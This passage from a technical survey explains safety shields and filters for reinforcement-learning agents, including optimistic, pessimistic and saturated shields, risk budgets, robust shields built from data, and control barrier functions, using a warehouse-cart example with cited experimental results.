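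More memory wouldn't help, because the limit depends on what the cart would do in both aisles, and each run's history covers only the one it visits. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to other limits by putting a random step before the example, chosen so that the whole task meets its limit exactly when the original part meets the limit of 0.5.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

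No shield can have both properties, so designers have to give up part of one. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which may let the agent exceed the limit, and a pessimistic shield, which may block safe policies.

Let ν be the limit, V_min(s) the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q_min(s, d) the probability of harm after choice d if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A choice can be a single action or a random mixture. The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk along the current run, weighting each step by the probability of getting there, and allows a choice while

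Σ Pr(history up to step k) · (Q_min(sₖ, dₖ) − V_min(sₖ)) ≤ ν − V_min(s₀)

The pessimistic shield uses V_max and Q_max, the corresponding figures for an agent that acts as dangerously as possible. It adds up how much risk the agent has avoided and allows a choice once

Σ Pr(history up to step k) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ)) ≥ V_max(s₀) − ν

If the sum doesn't satisfy its condition, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

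In a shift of three trips with a risk limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield allows the first two crossings, which add 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the total. A third would bring the total to 0.271, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case, three crossings with a total risk of 0.271, which the agent must reduce by at least 0.071. It therefore blocks a crossing on the first trip. The detour lowers the worst case by 0.081 to 0.19, so the cart may cross on both remaining trips. Both shields allow two crossings and stay within the limit.

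The optimistic and pessimistic shields behave very differently in the example with two aisles. When the cart is in the north, the optimistic shield assumes a safe choice in the south, so it calculates a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit. When the cart is in the south, it assumes a safe choice in the north. It therefore allows both risky routes, and a contact is certain if the agent takes them. The pessimistic shield assumes the risky choice in the other aisle, so it blocks both risky routes, although the limit would allow one.

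A shield is saturated if it is safe but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows the risky route only in the north and another only in the south. Others divide the risk, for instance by allowing the cart to take the risky route with probability up to 0.3 in the north and 0.7 in the south. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly.

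They approach a saturated shield step by step instead. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices, each recorded with the history that led to it. For each choice, they calculate the highest probability of harm that any permitted policy could cause if the shield also allowed that choice, and they add the choice if this probability stays within the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of the log. If the risky northern route appears first, the shield allows it and later rejects the southern one.

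An online version collects the log while the agent runs. It blocks a new choice the first time it comes up, then updates the shield between episodes. Updating within an episode would be unsafe. Starting from the same initial shield, an episode that goes north would add the northern risk before the cart acted, and one that goes south would add the southern risk. Each addition looks acceptable alone, but together they make a contact certain.

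Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, with three agents and three limits for each. The table shows some results at a limit of 0.2 for an agent that pursues reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of harm and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Power management | Small drone task | Large drone task |
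|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Absolute | 0, 77% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479, 100% | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.165, 100% | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0, 77% | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Built from a log | 0.097, 91% | 0.200, 66% | 0.200, 74% |
| Built online | 0.062, 87% | 0.160, 54% | 0.197, 73% |

The pessimistic shield was no more useful than the absolute one in these tasks. The optimistic shield rarely interfered, even when the agent was well over the limit. The shields built from data stayed within the limit and allowed much more than the absolute shield, especially in the drone tasks. The additive δ-shield did better than either of them in the large drone task, but this result isn't guaranteed. In the power-management task, it allowed every choice even when the limit was 0.01, and the probability of harm was 48 times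 the limit.

Shields built from a log used a million steps of the agent's behaviour, although in most cases about 40,000 steps brought the share of allowed choices close to its final value. The online shield was the slowest, but it handled at least 700 decisions per second. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that ignore the agent's history, which sometimes did as well as those that use it, or better. In power management, one allowed 92% of choices at a risk of 0.155. In the large drone task, such a shield allowed no more choices than the absolute one. The study measured allowed choices rather than reward, so a shield that allows 74% of choices might still block the few that bring the most reward.

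### Carrying a risk budget in the state

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the agent commit to its plans, which removes the need to guess them. It adds to each state a risk budget q, the highest probability of causing harm that the agent is still allowed from that state on. At the start, q equals the limit.

At every step, the agent chooses an action a and declares a budget α(s′) for each possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice only if

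Σ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q, and α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′. If the agent chooses randomly among actions, the first condition applies to the average over them.

The budget for a harmful state has to be 1, because β is 1 there. Since the average budget never increases from one step to the next, the probability of ending in a harmful state can't exceed the initial budget. This guarantee holds during and after training, for any policy the agent tries.

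In the shift with a limit of 0.2, each crossing has a 0.1 probability of contact, which uses a budget of 1. If the cart crosses on its first trip, the budget q′ for the outcome without contact must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, so it is at most 0.111. After a second crossing without contact, the budget is at most 0.0123. This is less than the 0.1 risk of a third crossing, but the cart may still cross with a probability of 0.123, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2.

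The usual way to compute the lowest achievable risk starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. A shield using that estimate could approve unsafe choices. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which tightens an upper and a lower bound on this risk, and take the upper bound as β. They prove that if β is exact, the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best policy within the risk limit. If β is approximate, the reward approaches that optimum as β improves, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

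This shield is safe and still leaves the best safe policy available. That is compatible with the impossibility proof because the two results differ in what the shield knows and controls. Heck and colleagues' shield receives only the history of the current run and the agent's present choice. With a risk budget, the cart in the two-aisle example has to divide its 0.5 before the dispatcher sends it anywhere. It can declare 1 for the north and 0 for the south, or the reverse, and then take the risky route in the aisle given 1. It can't declare 1 for both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds 0.5. When the cart reaches the north aisle, its budget there already accounts for the risk it allotted to the south.

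With exact bounds, every policy within the limit has a counterpart under the budget that declares the original policy's true risk in each next state. But designers can't attach this shield to a finished policy that makes no declarations without first calculating the right budgets from the whole policy, including what it does in states that the current run never visits. The optimality result therefore concerns agents that learn to manage a budget, while the impossibility result concerns shields that must work with any policy as it is.

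Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO with their shield in six simulated environments, including a media-streaming task, grid worlds with bombs or lava, and Pac-Man. The limits on the probability of harm ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six, and in the four grid worlds its reward approached the maximum of 1. The safety model for Pac-Man left out the coins, which don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, but it still had more than 100,000 states.

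The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the two lava worlds, where the shortest route was too dangerous. It also has more to learn, because it has to choose budgets as well as actions. CPO and PPO-Lag appeared to learn the constraints but failed to earn good rewards in every environment. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.5, CPO found the best policy in two environments, though more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lag found it in neither.

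The comparison favours the shield in some ways. The shielded agent had a correct model of the dangers, while the other agents had to learn about them from experience. PPO-Lag also started with a multiplier of 10 in tasks where the total reward was at most 1, which may have made it too cautious to learn them.

A risk budget also requires a more detailed model than an absolute shield does. An absolute shield depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it still blocks the crossing if new staff make contacts more likely. A shield with a risk budget relies on the old contact rate, so it would let the cart exceed the limit, just as a policy trained at that rate would.

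## Building a shield from a model learned from data

A cart that has crossed the work zone 20 times without a contact has an estimated contact rate of zero. If the true rate is 0.1 per crossing, 20 crossings without a contact still happen 12% of the time. A shield that treats the estimate as exact would then allow every crossing, and the cart would cause ten times the permitted contacts. The designers can guard against this by building the shield from the highest contact rate that is plausible given the data.

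### Upper bounds from counts

The Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range of plausible rates. Its upper end is the highest rate at which the observed number of contacts, or fewer, would still occur with some small chosen probability. The lower end is the lowest rate at which the observed number, or more, would occur with that probability. If the true rate is p, the chance of no contacts in n crossings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

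1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20, the bound is 0.139. "95%" means that the method gives a bound below the true rate for at most 5% of datasets. For example, suppose the true rate is 0.1. After 29 crossings without a contact, the bound is 0.098, which is slightly too low, but the chance of 29 such crossings is only 4.7%.

Suppose the shield limits the chance of a contact to 0.01 per trip and lets the cart choose at random. The cart can then cross on a share of trips equal to 0.01 divided by the contact rate that the shield assumes, or on every trip if that rate is 0.01 or less. The table shows what happens when the true rate is 0.1:

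| Contacts in 20 crossings | Chance of this result | Estimated rate | True contacts per trip, using the estimate | 95% upper bound | True contacts per trip, using the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.139 | 0.0072 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.216 | 0.0046 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.283 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.15 | 0.0067 | 0.344 | 0.0029 |

A shield built on the estimate breaks the limit whenever the cart has had fewer than two contacts, which happens 39% of the time. A shield built on the upper bound always keeps to the limit here, but it earns less reward. After two contacts, when the estimate is exactly right, it gives up about two thirds of the extra reward that the limit allows. A shield that can only allow or block an action, without randomizing, would block crossing in every row.

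### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of caution to whole tasks. Their shield uses a risk budget like the one in the previous section, but it needs only a range for each transition probability. It works as follows:

1. For each state and action, collect samples of the next state from past runs or a simulator. Only transitions that affect safety matter.
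2. For each possible next state, calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval that has at most a probability τ of missing the true value.
3. Combine the intervals into a robust Markov decision process, which includes every set of transition probabilities that fits the intervals and adds up to 1.
4. Compute the worst-case risk β(s) for each state s. This is the probability of harm if the agent acts as safely as possible while an imaginary adversary picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow.
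5. At run time, give the agent a violation budget equal to the permitted probability of harm, p, and enforce it as before. The least budget that the agent may declare for a next state is now that state's worst-case risk, and the shield averages the declared budgets under the most harmful probabilities.

The fourth step solves a version of the Bellman equation. In states that break the rule, β is 1. Elsewhere,

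β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed probabilities P of Σ P(s′) β(s′) ]

Suppose a crossing ends in delivery with probability 0.5 to 0.9, a stall inside the zone with probability 0.1 to 0.3, or a contact with probability 0 to 0.14. A stalled cart has a worst-case risk of 0.2. The adversary sets the chance of contact to 0.14 and the chance of a stall to 0.3, which leaves 0.56 for delivery. The worst-case risk of crossing is then 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.2.

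The soundness theorem assumes that the true transition probabilities lie within the intervals and that the worst-case risk at the start is at most p. Under these conditions, every policy that complies with the shield obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − p in the real environment, both during and after training. If the model has ψ transitions, the probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 1 − ψτ, which is the overall confidence in the guarantee.

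The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities. With p = 0.01 and 95% confidence, up to 5% of datasets could produce a shield that allows more than a 1% risk, and the theorem doesn't limit how much more. A warehouse that built its shield from one of these datasets would use that faulty shield on every trip, so the error wouldn't average out.

Splitting the permitted error among many transitions widens each interval. With 1,000 transitions and 95% overall confidence, τ is 0.00005, and the interval divides τ equally between its two ends. Twenty crossings without a contact then give an upper bound of 0.41 instead of 0.139. Bringing the bound back to 0.139 would take 71 such crossings. The data needed for each action grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, so large models remain possible.

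Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, then for any policy that is safe under every model in the intervals, the shield allows one that earns as much reward. Under further assumptions, the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy in the real environment as more data narrow the intervals.

### Transitions that never appear in the data

No amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 detours without a contact, the 95% upper bound on the contact rate is 0.003. This is small for a single trip, but at that rate the chance of a contact in the next 1,000 trips would be 95%. If the rule must hold forever and the data can't rule out a contact on either route, the worst-case risk is 1 and no useful shield exists.

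The designers can solve this by supplying the model's graph, which lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. If they know that nobody can enter the detour, they leave out the transition from the detour to a contact, so the adversary can't use it.

If designers don't know the transition graph, they can assume that every transition that exists has at least some minimum probability, p_min. Once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, they can rule out any other transition, because its probability would have to be below p_min. For 95% confidence, this takes 59 detours that all end in delivery if p_min = 0.05, and 299 if p_min = 0.01.

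The guarantee then depends on the assumed minimum probability, p_min, not being set too high. Suppose the designers set p_min to 0.01, but a forklift backs into the detour on one trip in 1,000. There is a 74% chance that no forklift appears in 299 detours, and the shield would then treat the detour as free of risk.

An action that never appears in the data has a probability interval from 0 to 1 for each outcome that the graph allows. This guards against the extrapolation errors described earlier, because a robust shield built from a log of only detours would assume that every crossing could end in a contact.

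### Tests against shields built on point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields that treat the observed frequencies as exact. They used two variants each of three environments:

- In media streaming, the agent keeps a buffer from running empty but must not use the fast download option too often. A second variant replaces the count of fast downloads with a danger level that changes at random.
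- In a gridworld, the agent heads for coloured goals while avoiding bombs. In the second variant, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more.
- In Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. In the second variant, its moves sometimes go in the wrong direction.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for each state and action, and set the overall confidence of the robust shields to 95%. Agents were then trained with PPO on three random seeds. Robust shields met the required safety level in these tests wherever they could be built. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to satisfy the rule, as in the second Pacman variant. Agents using shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards, but they frequently fell short of the required safety level with small to moderate numbers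 of samples. As the number of samples increased, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the true probabilities.

Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. If a policy breaks no rule in 15 episodes, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is still 18%. That is strong evidence in four of the six tasks, which required the agent to follow the rule in only half of its runs. But Pacman required 95% and the medic task 99%, and 15 episodes can't confirm either level. Pooling the three seeds would give 45 episodes and lower the bound to 6.4%, which is still too high for both.

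A single violation is also weak evidence that a policy falls short, because a policy that meets the 95% requirement exactly has a 54% chance of at least one violation in 15 episodes. The point-estimate shields fell short at several sample sizes, which is harder to attribute to chance. For the robust shields in the two strictest tasks, the theorem is better evidence than the experiment.

The simulator also made it easy to sample dangerous actions. On a real warehouse floor, 20 crossings would cause two contacts on average. The designers could use a simulator or past records instead, but the intervals would then describe the contact rate in the simulator or in the past.

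### Building the shield from a log or during training

When the only data are a fixed log, the designers can't ask for more samples of a rare action. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from such a log, assuming that the graph is known. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a margin of

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

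on each side of an estimate based on N samples, where δ is the permitted error. This is simple to calculate but wide for rare harms. After 20 crossings without a contact, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.30 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.17 with Clopper-Pearson. To bring it down to 0.01, the cart would need about 18,400 crossings without a contact with the first method and 368 with the second.

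Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two methods for improving on a logged policy and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average reward of the worst 1% of shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs. However, Galesloot and colleagues inferred safety from reward. Unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative score showed that a policy could cause harm, but a policy with a positive score could still be unsafe. The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up, as they do with the additive δ-shield.

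An agent that can still act in the environment can update its shield as it learns, but a cautious shield may block the experience needed to correct it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of moves it makes at random. Like any random exploration, this can stay within the warehouse's limit but would break a strict prohibition.

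Designers can also collect the data using a shield with a risk budget. Before the first crossing, the upper bound on the contact rate is 1, so a limit of 0.01 lets the cart cross on one trip in a hundred. The cart would stay within its limit even if every crossing ended in a contact. As data arrive, the bound falls and the cart can cross more often. If the designers recalculate the bound repeatedly, they have to divide the permitted error among the updates, as they would among repeated release tests.

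Brorholt and colleagues tested their method in five simulated environments, running each configuration 100 times. In most environments, the updated shield allowed about as many violations as a shield built from the true probabilities. But shields based on worst-case intervals weren't always safer than optimistic ones. In an aircraft task, the agent often visited states on an imperfect route, which narrowed the intervals there and made the route look safer than the alternatives. The cautious shield then kept the agent on that route, even though an unexplored one might have been safer.

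Point estimates can also be too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues used a strong prior that treats all possible outcomes as equally likely. With that prior, the estimated contact rate for a cart that had crossed 20 times without a contact would be 9/38, or 0.24, well above the 95% upper bound of 0.139. In one of their tasks, the agent with this estimator almost never left its starting area.

### Shielding with a learned cost critic

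All these shields need a finite model of the states that matter for safety. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the model with a cost critic, which estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve after each action. The agent again has a budget, now for expected discounted cost, and declares how much of it each action may use. The shield raises any declared amount that is below the critic's estimate. If the average amount then exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average fits.

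If the cart proposes to cross on every trip and the critic correctly estimates 0.1 contacts, the shield replaces 90% of the crossings with detours, which meets the limit of 0.01. If the critic estimates only 0.02, as it might if most of its data came from night trips, the shield replaces only half of them and the cart exceeds the limit.

The safety theorem for ProSh accounts for such errors. If x₀ is the starting budget, at least as large as the critic's lowest possible cost requires, then

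expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The cart makes one decision per trip, so γ is effectively 0. If its critic estimates the cost of crossing at zero after 20 lucky crossings, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21. The cart's actual cost is 0.1. In a long task with γ = 0.99, the same critic error would add 20 to the bound.

Designers can calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from counts, but they can't observe Δ, which, like the ε in CPO's bound, covers unvisited states. The theorem shows how critic errors affect safety, but designers therefore can't use it to determine whether a particular policy is safe. They can leave a margin by starting with a budget below the limit, but they have to guess how large the margin should be.

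ProSh also changes how the critic learns. Its parent algorithm, TD3, uses the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimating reward. Doing the same for cost would make dangerous actions look safer than they are, so ProSh uses a weighted combination of the lower estimate and the average of the two. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.08 and the weights are equal, the result is 0.035. This reduces the underestimation, but the result never exceeds the average, so it isn't an upper bound on the true cost.

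ProSh was tested on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. Its cost stayed below the limit throughout training in the two speed tasks and after a few steps in the two circling tasks. In the two tasks with goals and hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. Only a PPO version of Saute RL was reliably safe in those two tasks, and it earned very little reward. ProSh seems useful for robots whose states are too complex to count, but less suitable for a strict prohibition.

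### When the agent can't observe the state

A shield also requires information about which state the agent is in. Suppose two aisles look the same to the cart's camera, but a left turn leads into the work zone in one and a right turn does in the other. The shield could block the unsafe turn if it had the cart's location, but with only the camera image, it can't rule out either turn leading into the work zone.

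Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) handle this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* by tracking the set of all states that fit the agent's past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some plan would keep it safe no matter which state in the resulting set it is in. The shield would have to act before the cart entered either aisle, for example by sending it past a marker that tells the aisles apart.

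This shield uses the model's graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities, so errors in the estimated probabilities don't affect it. For a rule that only prohibits certain states, the graph may include transitions that don't exist, but it must not leave out any that do. Likewise, if the camera sometimes misses a person, the model has to keep "person present" among the possible states after the camera reports the zone clear. A camera that often makes mistakes would leave so many possible states that the shield might block almost every action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) address shielding for agents with unreliable perception.

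Carr and colleagues tested their shield in six grid-based tasks. An agent broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. They also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. The agent broke the rule in 1,867 episodes when they removed the shield suddenly, and in 27 when they phased it out. The agent had learned much of the safe behaviour by then, but not all of it.

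### When the environment changes after the data were gathered

The confidence level of a learned shield applies to the environment that produced the data. Suppose the warehouse records 1,000 crossings with 100 contacts. The 95% upper bound on the contact rate is 0.117, so the shield lets the cart cross on 8.5% of trips. If new staff then double the contact rate to 0.2, the cart causes 0.017 contacts per trip and exceeds its limit. A shield based on only 20 crossings with two contacts would have used an upper bound of 0.283 and kept the cart within the limit. A larger dataset narrows the interval around the old rate, so a smaller increase in the rate can put the cart over its limit.

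Collecting new data helps only slowly if the designers keep the old data. After another 1,000 crossings at the new rate, the combined estimate would be about 0.15, still well below 0.2. Brorholt and colleagues assume an unchanging environment, and their method keeps every observation. They point to other shields that adapt to change, but these need the equations that govern the environment. The designers could instead calculate the bound from recent crossings only, or widen it in advance for expected changes, such as seasonal hiring.

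Even a shield that depends only on the graph can fail if a new transition appears. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may break its rule when the model's graph differs from the real one. If the warehouse cuts a doorway between the detour and the work zone, people can step in front of a cart on the detour. The old graph lacks this transition, so the shield would keep allowing the detour until someone added the transition to the graph.

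## Correcting actions in continuous control

Most of the shields described so far choose from a short list of actions, such as crossing or taking the detour. A cart that sets its own steering angle and acceleration has infinitely many possible actions, so a shield can't list them all. Designers could divide each control into 20 steps, but a robot arm with six joints would then have 64 million possible actions. A coarse list can also leave out the only safe action.

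The usual alternative is a safety filter, which works like a post-shield but replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over all actions u that the filter judges safe

The difficulty is in judging which actions are safe.

### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for systems such as robots and datacentre cooling units. It needs no formula for how the system works. A model learns from logs of past actions to predict the next value of a constrained quantity c:

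c(next) ≈ c(now) + g · u

Here g lists how strongly each control affects c in the present state. Because the prediction is linear in u, a single limit C gives an exact solution:

u = u_proposed − max(0, (c + g · u_proposed − C) / (g · g)) × g

Suppose the cart must stay within 0.5 m of the centre of its aisle and is now 0.4 m away. Each degree of steering adds 0.03 m to this offset by the next step, and each extra 0.1 m/s of speed adds 0.04 m. The policy proposes 4 degrees and 0.2 m/s, which would take the cart to 0.6 m. The formula reduces these to 2.8 degrees and 0.04 m/s, which takes the cart to the 0.5 m limit.

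Which action is nearest depends on the units. If the designers measured speed in m/s instead of tenths of a m/s, the filter would leave the steering at almost 4 degrees and slow the cart by 0.05 m/s. They should therefore scale the controls so that equal numerical changes are equally undesirable.

Dalal and colleagues report that the layer prevented every violation in their simulated physics tasks, where reshaping the reward failed. But the result depends on the accuracy of the linear prediction. If the true effects of steering and speed are a third larger than the model's estimates, the corrected action takes the cart to 0.53 m, outside the limit.

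Predicting one step ahead may also be too late. Suppose the cart is heading for the edge of the work zone at 2 m/s, with 0.5 m left, and its computer chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. At the next step the cart will still be about 0.3 m from the edge, so it satisfies a limit on position alone. But if the brakes slow the cart by at most 2 m/s every second, it needs 1 m to stop, which is more than the 0.5 m it has.

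### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function accounts for this by measuring how much room the system has left, including the room it needs to stop. The function h(x) is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, define safety as forward invariance, which means that a system starting inside the set never leaves it. In a common form of the method, every state in the set must have an available action that satisfies

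dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never falls below zero. For many machines, dh/dt is linear in the action. Finding the nearest safe action is then a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear restrictions, which a computer can solve at every step. Ames and colleagues include the control objective in the same programme, with car control as their intended application.

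For the cart, let D be the distance to the edge, v the speed, u the acceleration and b the strongest braking available. Distance alone won't work as h, because its rate of change is −v, which the present acceleration doesn't affect. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this:

h = D − v² / (2b)

The condition then becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With b = 2 m/s², α = 5 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the filter allows the following:

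| Distance to the edge | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 3 m/s² |
| 1.4 m | 0.4 m | 0 |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

Suppose the cart carries a heavy load, so its brakes can deliver only 1.5 m/s², and the policy proposes to hold a constant 2 m/s. The filter begins to slow the cart 1.4 m from the zone. By the time the filter requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, the cart is moving at 1.71 m/s and needs 0.97 m to stop, but only 0.82 m remains. It stops 16 cm inside the zone.

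If the designers set b to 1.4 instead, the filter begins slowing the cart at 1.83 m. It never requires more than 1.4 m/s² of braking, which the loaded cart can deliver, so the cart stays out. However, the cart slows down 0.43 m earlier, even when it is empty and its brakes are strong. The guarantee assumes that the real brakes can deliver at least b and that corrections are continuous, so a computer that acts ten times a second needs some extra margin.

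### Backup controllers and reachability

Finding a suitable h is hard for a complicated machine. A predictive filter instead uses simulation to check whether the system can be kept safe after the proposed action. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger published one for nonlinear systems in 2021, called a "predictive safety filter". In a simple version, the filter simulates one step of the proposed action, followed by a trusted backup controller. It accepts the action only if the simulated system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

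For the cart, the backup could be full braking. Suppose the cart checks its action every half second, is moving at 2 m/s and proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². It would travel 1.125 m before the next check and reach 2.5 m/s, after which braking at 2 m/s² would take another 1.56 m. The total is 2.69 m, so the filter accepts the action if 3 m are left and brakes if only 2.5 m are left. If it accepts this action and rejects the next one, the cart can still stop, because the earlier check confirmed that braking from there would work.

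This guarantee holds only if the model is accurate and the backup works. The choice of backup also limits what the filter allows. If the backup can only brake, the filter rejects an approach that would be safe if the cart steered aside.

Reachability analysis avoids this restriction by computing the largest safe set, allowing for every way the agent could act and every disturbance. This set is the continuous counterpart of the safe region that an absolute shield uses. The Hamilton-Jacobi version solves a differential equation over the whole state space, usually on a grid. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for the cart's distance and speed, 100 million for four dimensions, and a trillion for six. Designers of larger systems therefore often settle for a smaller safe set that is easier to compute.

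### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a backup controller with a Gaussian process model that the agent learns during training. The model predicts a quantity as a normal distribution, which is narrow near past data and wider farther away. If the cart has often braked with light loads but never with heavy ones, the model's predictions for heavy loads are uncertain, and the shield accounts for a wider range of possible outcomes.

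The method works as follows:

1. Before training, engineers design a simple backup controller and compute an invariant set of states that the system never leaves under that controller.
2. At each step, the Gaussian processes predict the effect of the proposed action followed by N steps of backup control. Each prediction is an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with probability at least 1 − ε.
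3. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise it runs the backup.
4. New data updates the model. The policy practises inside the model, where a crash does no harm.

The chance of a violation during a run is at most the sum of the ε values over its steps. With ε = 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of completing the run without a violation is at least 90%.

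An earlier approach estimates the risk by simulating many random outcomes. For ε = 0.00001 and 99% confidence, each check needs about 460,000 samples according to the formula that Goodall and Belardinelli quote. They state 46,000, which is the figure for ε = 0.0001. Their own method calculates the ellipsoids directly and needs no samples.

The guarantee assumes that the backup and its invariant set are correct, that the system responds smoothly, that the model's error bounds hold and that the predictions are close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption, and it failed at 13 of 21 time steps in their first obstacle task. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect deviations too small to matter in practice. Still, a tolerance of 0.00001 depends on very rare outcomes, where small deviations can matter. They also take the size of the ellipsoids from the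 normal distribution of a single variable, which seems to be a mistake. With four variables and ε = 0.00001, an ellipsoid of that size misses the true state about 0.1% of the time, 100 times the intended rate.

The experiments compared the shield with four methods on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. CPO and PPO-Lag limit expected cost. Model predictive shielding (MPS) and its extension DMPS use a backup controller with a known model. Each entry below gives the average return and the probability of staying safe at the end of training.

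| Task | Recovery shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving | 30.7, 1.000 | 65.1, 1.000 | 152.0, 0.980 | 171.0, 0.811 |
| Drive up a hill | 91.3, 1.000 | 81.2, 1.000 | −30.4, 0.995 | 73.2, 0.884 |
| Avoid an obstacle (harder version) | 22.9, 1.000 | 20.2, 1.000 | 15.3, 0.939 | 34.2, 0.000 |
| Drive with a speed limit | 23.0, 1.000 | 22.8, 1.000 | 22.9, 0.974 | 22.9, 0.000 |
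| Hopping robot | 1000, 1.000 | 1000, 1.000 | 1005, 0.976 | 624, 0.000 |

The recovery shield had a safety probability of 1.000 in all ten tasks. In seven, it earned or tied for the highest return of any perfectly safe method. The comparison is uneven because CPO and PPO-Lag had no backup controller, while MPS and DMPS had exact models and noise-free environments.

These results also exclude violations from early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates became accurate. A designer who can't accept such violations would have to collect data safely first, perhaps by running the backup with small variations.

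The hopping robot's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the shield overrode the policy at all 1,000 steps and the robot earned exactly the reward for staying upright. The backup chose every action because the engineers could verify only a small invariant set for such a complex machine.

### Proving safety for a family of models

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the assumptions behind Gaussian-process guarantees are almost impossible to check by experiment. Their method instead uses explicit bounds on the unknown quantities. Engineers write a model of the system and use a theorem prover to show that the controller is safe for every value within those bounds. As measurements tighten the bounds, the shield allows more actions, and the original proof still applies.

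Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point. As in the cart's half-second calculation, the shield checks that the distance travelled before the next decision plus the stopping distance fits in the space ahead. In one version, the relation between the commanded and actual acceleration is unknown, so the shield calculates the stopping distance from the weakest braking that the bounds allow.

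Suppose the warehouse knows that the cart's brakes deliver at least 1 m/s², and their true strength is 1.5 m/s². Each measurement has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the lower bound is too high. If the measurements average exactly 1.5, the cart's stopping distance at 2 m/s changes as follows:

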